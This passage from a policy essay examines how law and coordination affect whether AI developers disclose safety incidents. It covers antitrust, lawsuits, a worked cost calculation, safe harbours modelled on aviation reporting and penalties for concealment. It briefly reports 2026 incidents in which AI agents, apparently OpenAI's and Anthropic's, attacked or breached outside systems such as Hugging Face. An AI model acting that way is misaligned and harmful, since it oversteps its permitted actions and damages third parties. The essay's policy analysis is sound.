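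Common standards could also lead all three members to miss the same failures, if they ran the same approved tests. A body that collected incident reports and passed on lessons would avoid most of this risk, because members would learn what others had found and still choose their own tests.

Companies have often cited competition law as a reason for caution about coordinating on safety, since a court might object if rivals used safety talks to agree on prices or delay products. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and pointed to airlines as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

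Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff evidently see more need for an exemption. They proposed a narrow one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Lehane may be right about warnings of this kind, which resemble the cooperation the European Commission accepted in the diesel case. A joint agreement to slow development would be riskier, since it would restrict what each company sells. The exemption would still be useful if it removed an excuse for not sharing, because lawyers who are unsure of the rules tend to advise silence.

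### Legal action after disclosure

Developers may hesitate to disclose if they expect a lawsuit to follow. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed breaches by their agents.

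The California case is weak evidence that the authorities punish disclosure. The state is suing over the attack itself, and OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role after Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

Anthropic's position is more worrying. None of the victims it reached in July had noticed anything, so the incidents might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not disclosed them. It now faces a possible investigation, while reports of the Commission's plans do not mention Google or Meta, which confirmed their own incidents only after journalists had learned of them. The Commission may have good reasons for starting with the companies it chose, and an investigation need not end in a penalty. But a lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that a company is worse off if it discloses its incidents voluntarily.

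The law can make disclosing a failure cheaper than hiding it. Suppose that disclosure would cost a developer $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the developer hides the failure, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it, which would cost $300 million. Hiding it then costs $60 million on average, so a developer that cares only about money keeps quiet. Disclosure becomes cheaper if the law cuts its cost below $60 million, raises the cost of exposure above $500 million, or raises the chance of exposure above one third.

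A safe harbour encourages disclosure by reducing the legal risk to those who report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes to protect developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. As a voluntary alternative, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they report in good faith. The best evidence for safe harbours comes from aviation, where reports of near collisions collapsed when the FAA withdrew immunity.

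The comparison is imperfect because ASRS protects individuals from punishment, while a safe harbour for AI would mostly protect companies. A pilot gains little from carelessness and risks dying in a crash, whereas a company that skips tests may gain months on its rivals. If the company could escape the consequences by reporting what went wrong, it would have less reason to prevent the failure. Protection for employees, as in SB 53, is closer to the aviation model.

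Liability gives developers a reason to look for failures before they cause harm, and it lets victims recover their losses. But if a company can be sued for what it knew, its lawyers may prefer that nobody investigates. Penalties for concealment avoid some of this problem, but they must be large enough to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million for failing to report would hardly alter the calculation above. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which could alter it a great deal.

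A monopolist has fewer outsiders who could expose its failures, so a legislator who wanted it to disclose them would need heavier penalties, or inspectors with access to its records.

The two approaches can be combined, as aviation has done since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an honest mistake escapes punishment, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a developer that quickly reported a near miss and shared the lesson with its rivals, but leave it liable for damage and for anything it concealed. Under this rule, OpenAI could have reported its agents' behaviour in May without fear of a penalty, but would still have been liable for the attack in July.
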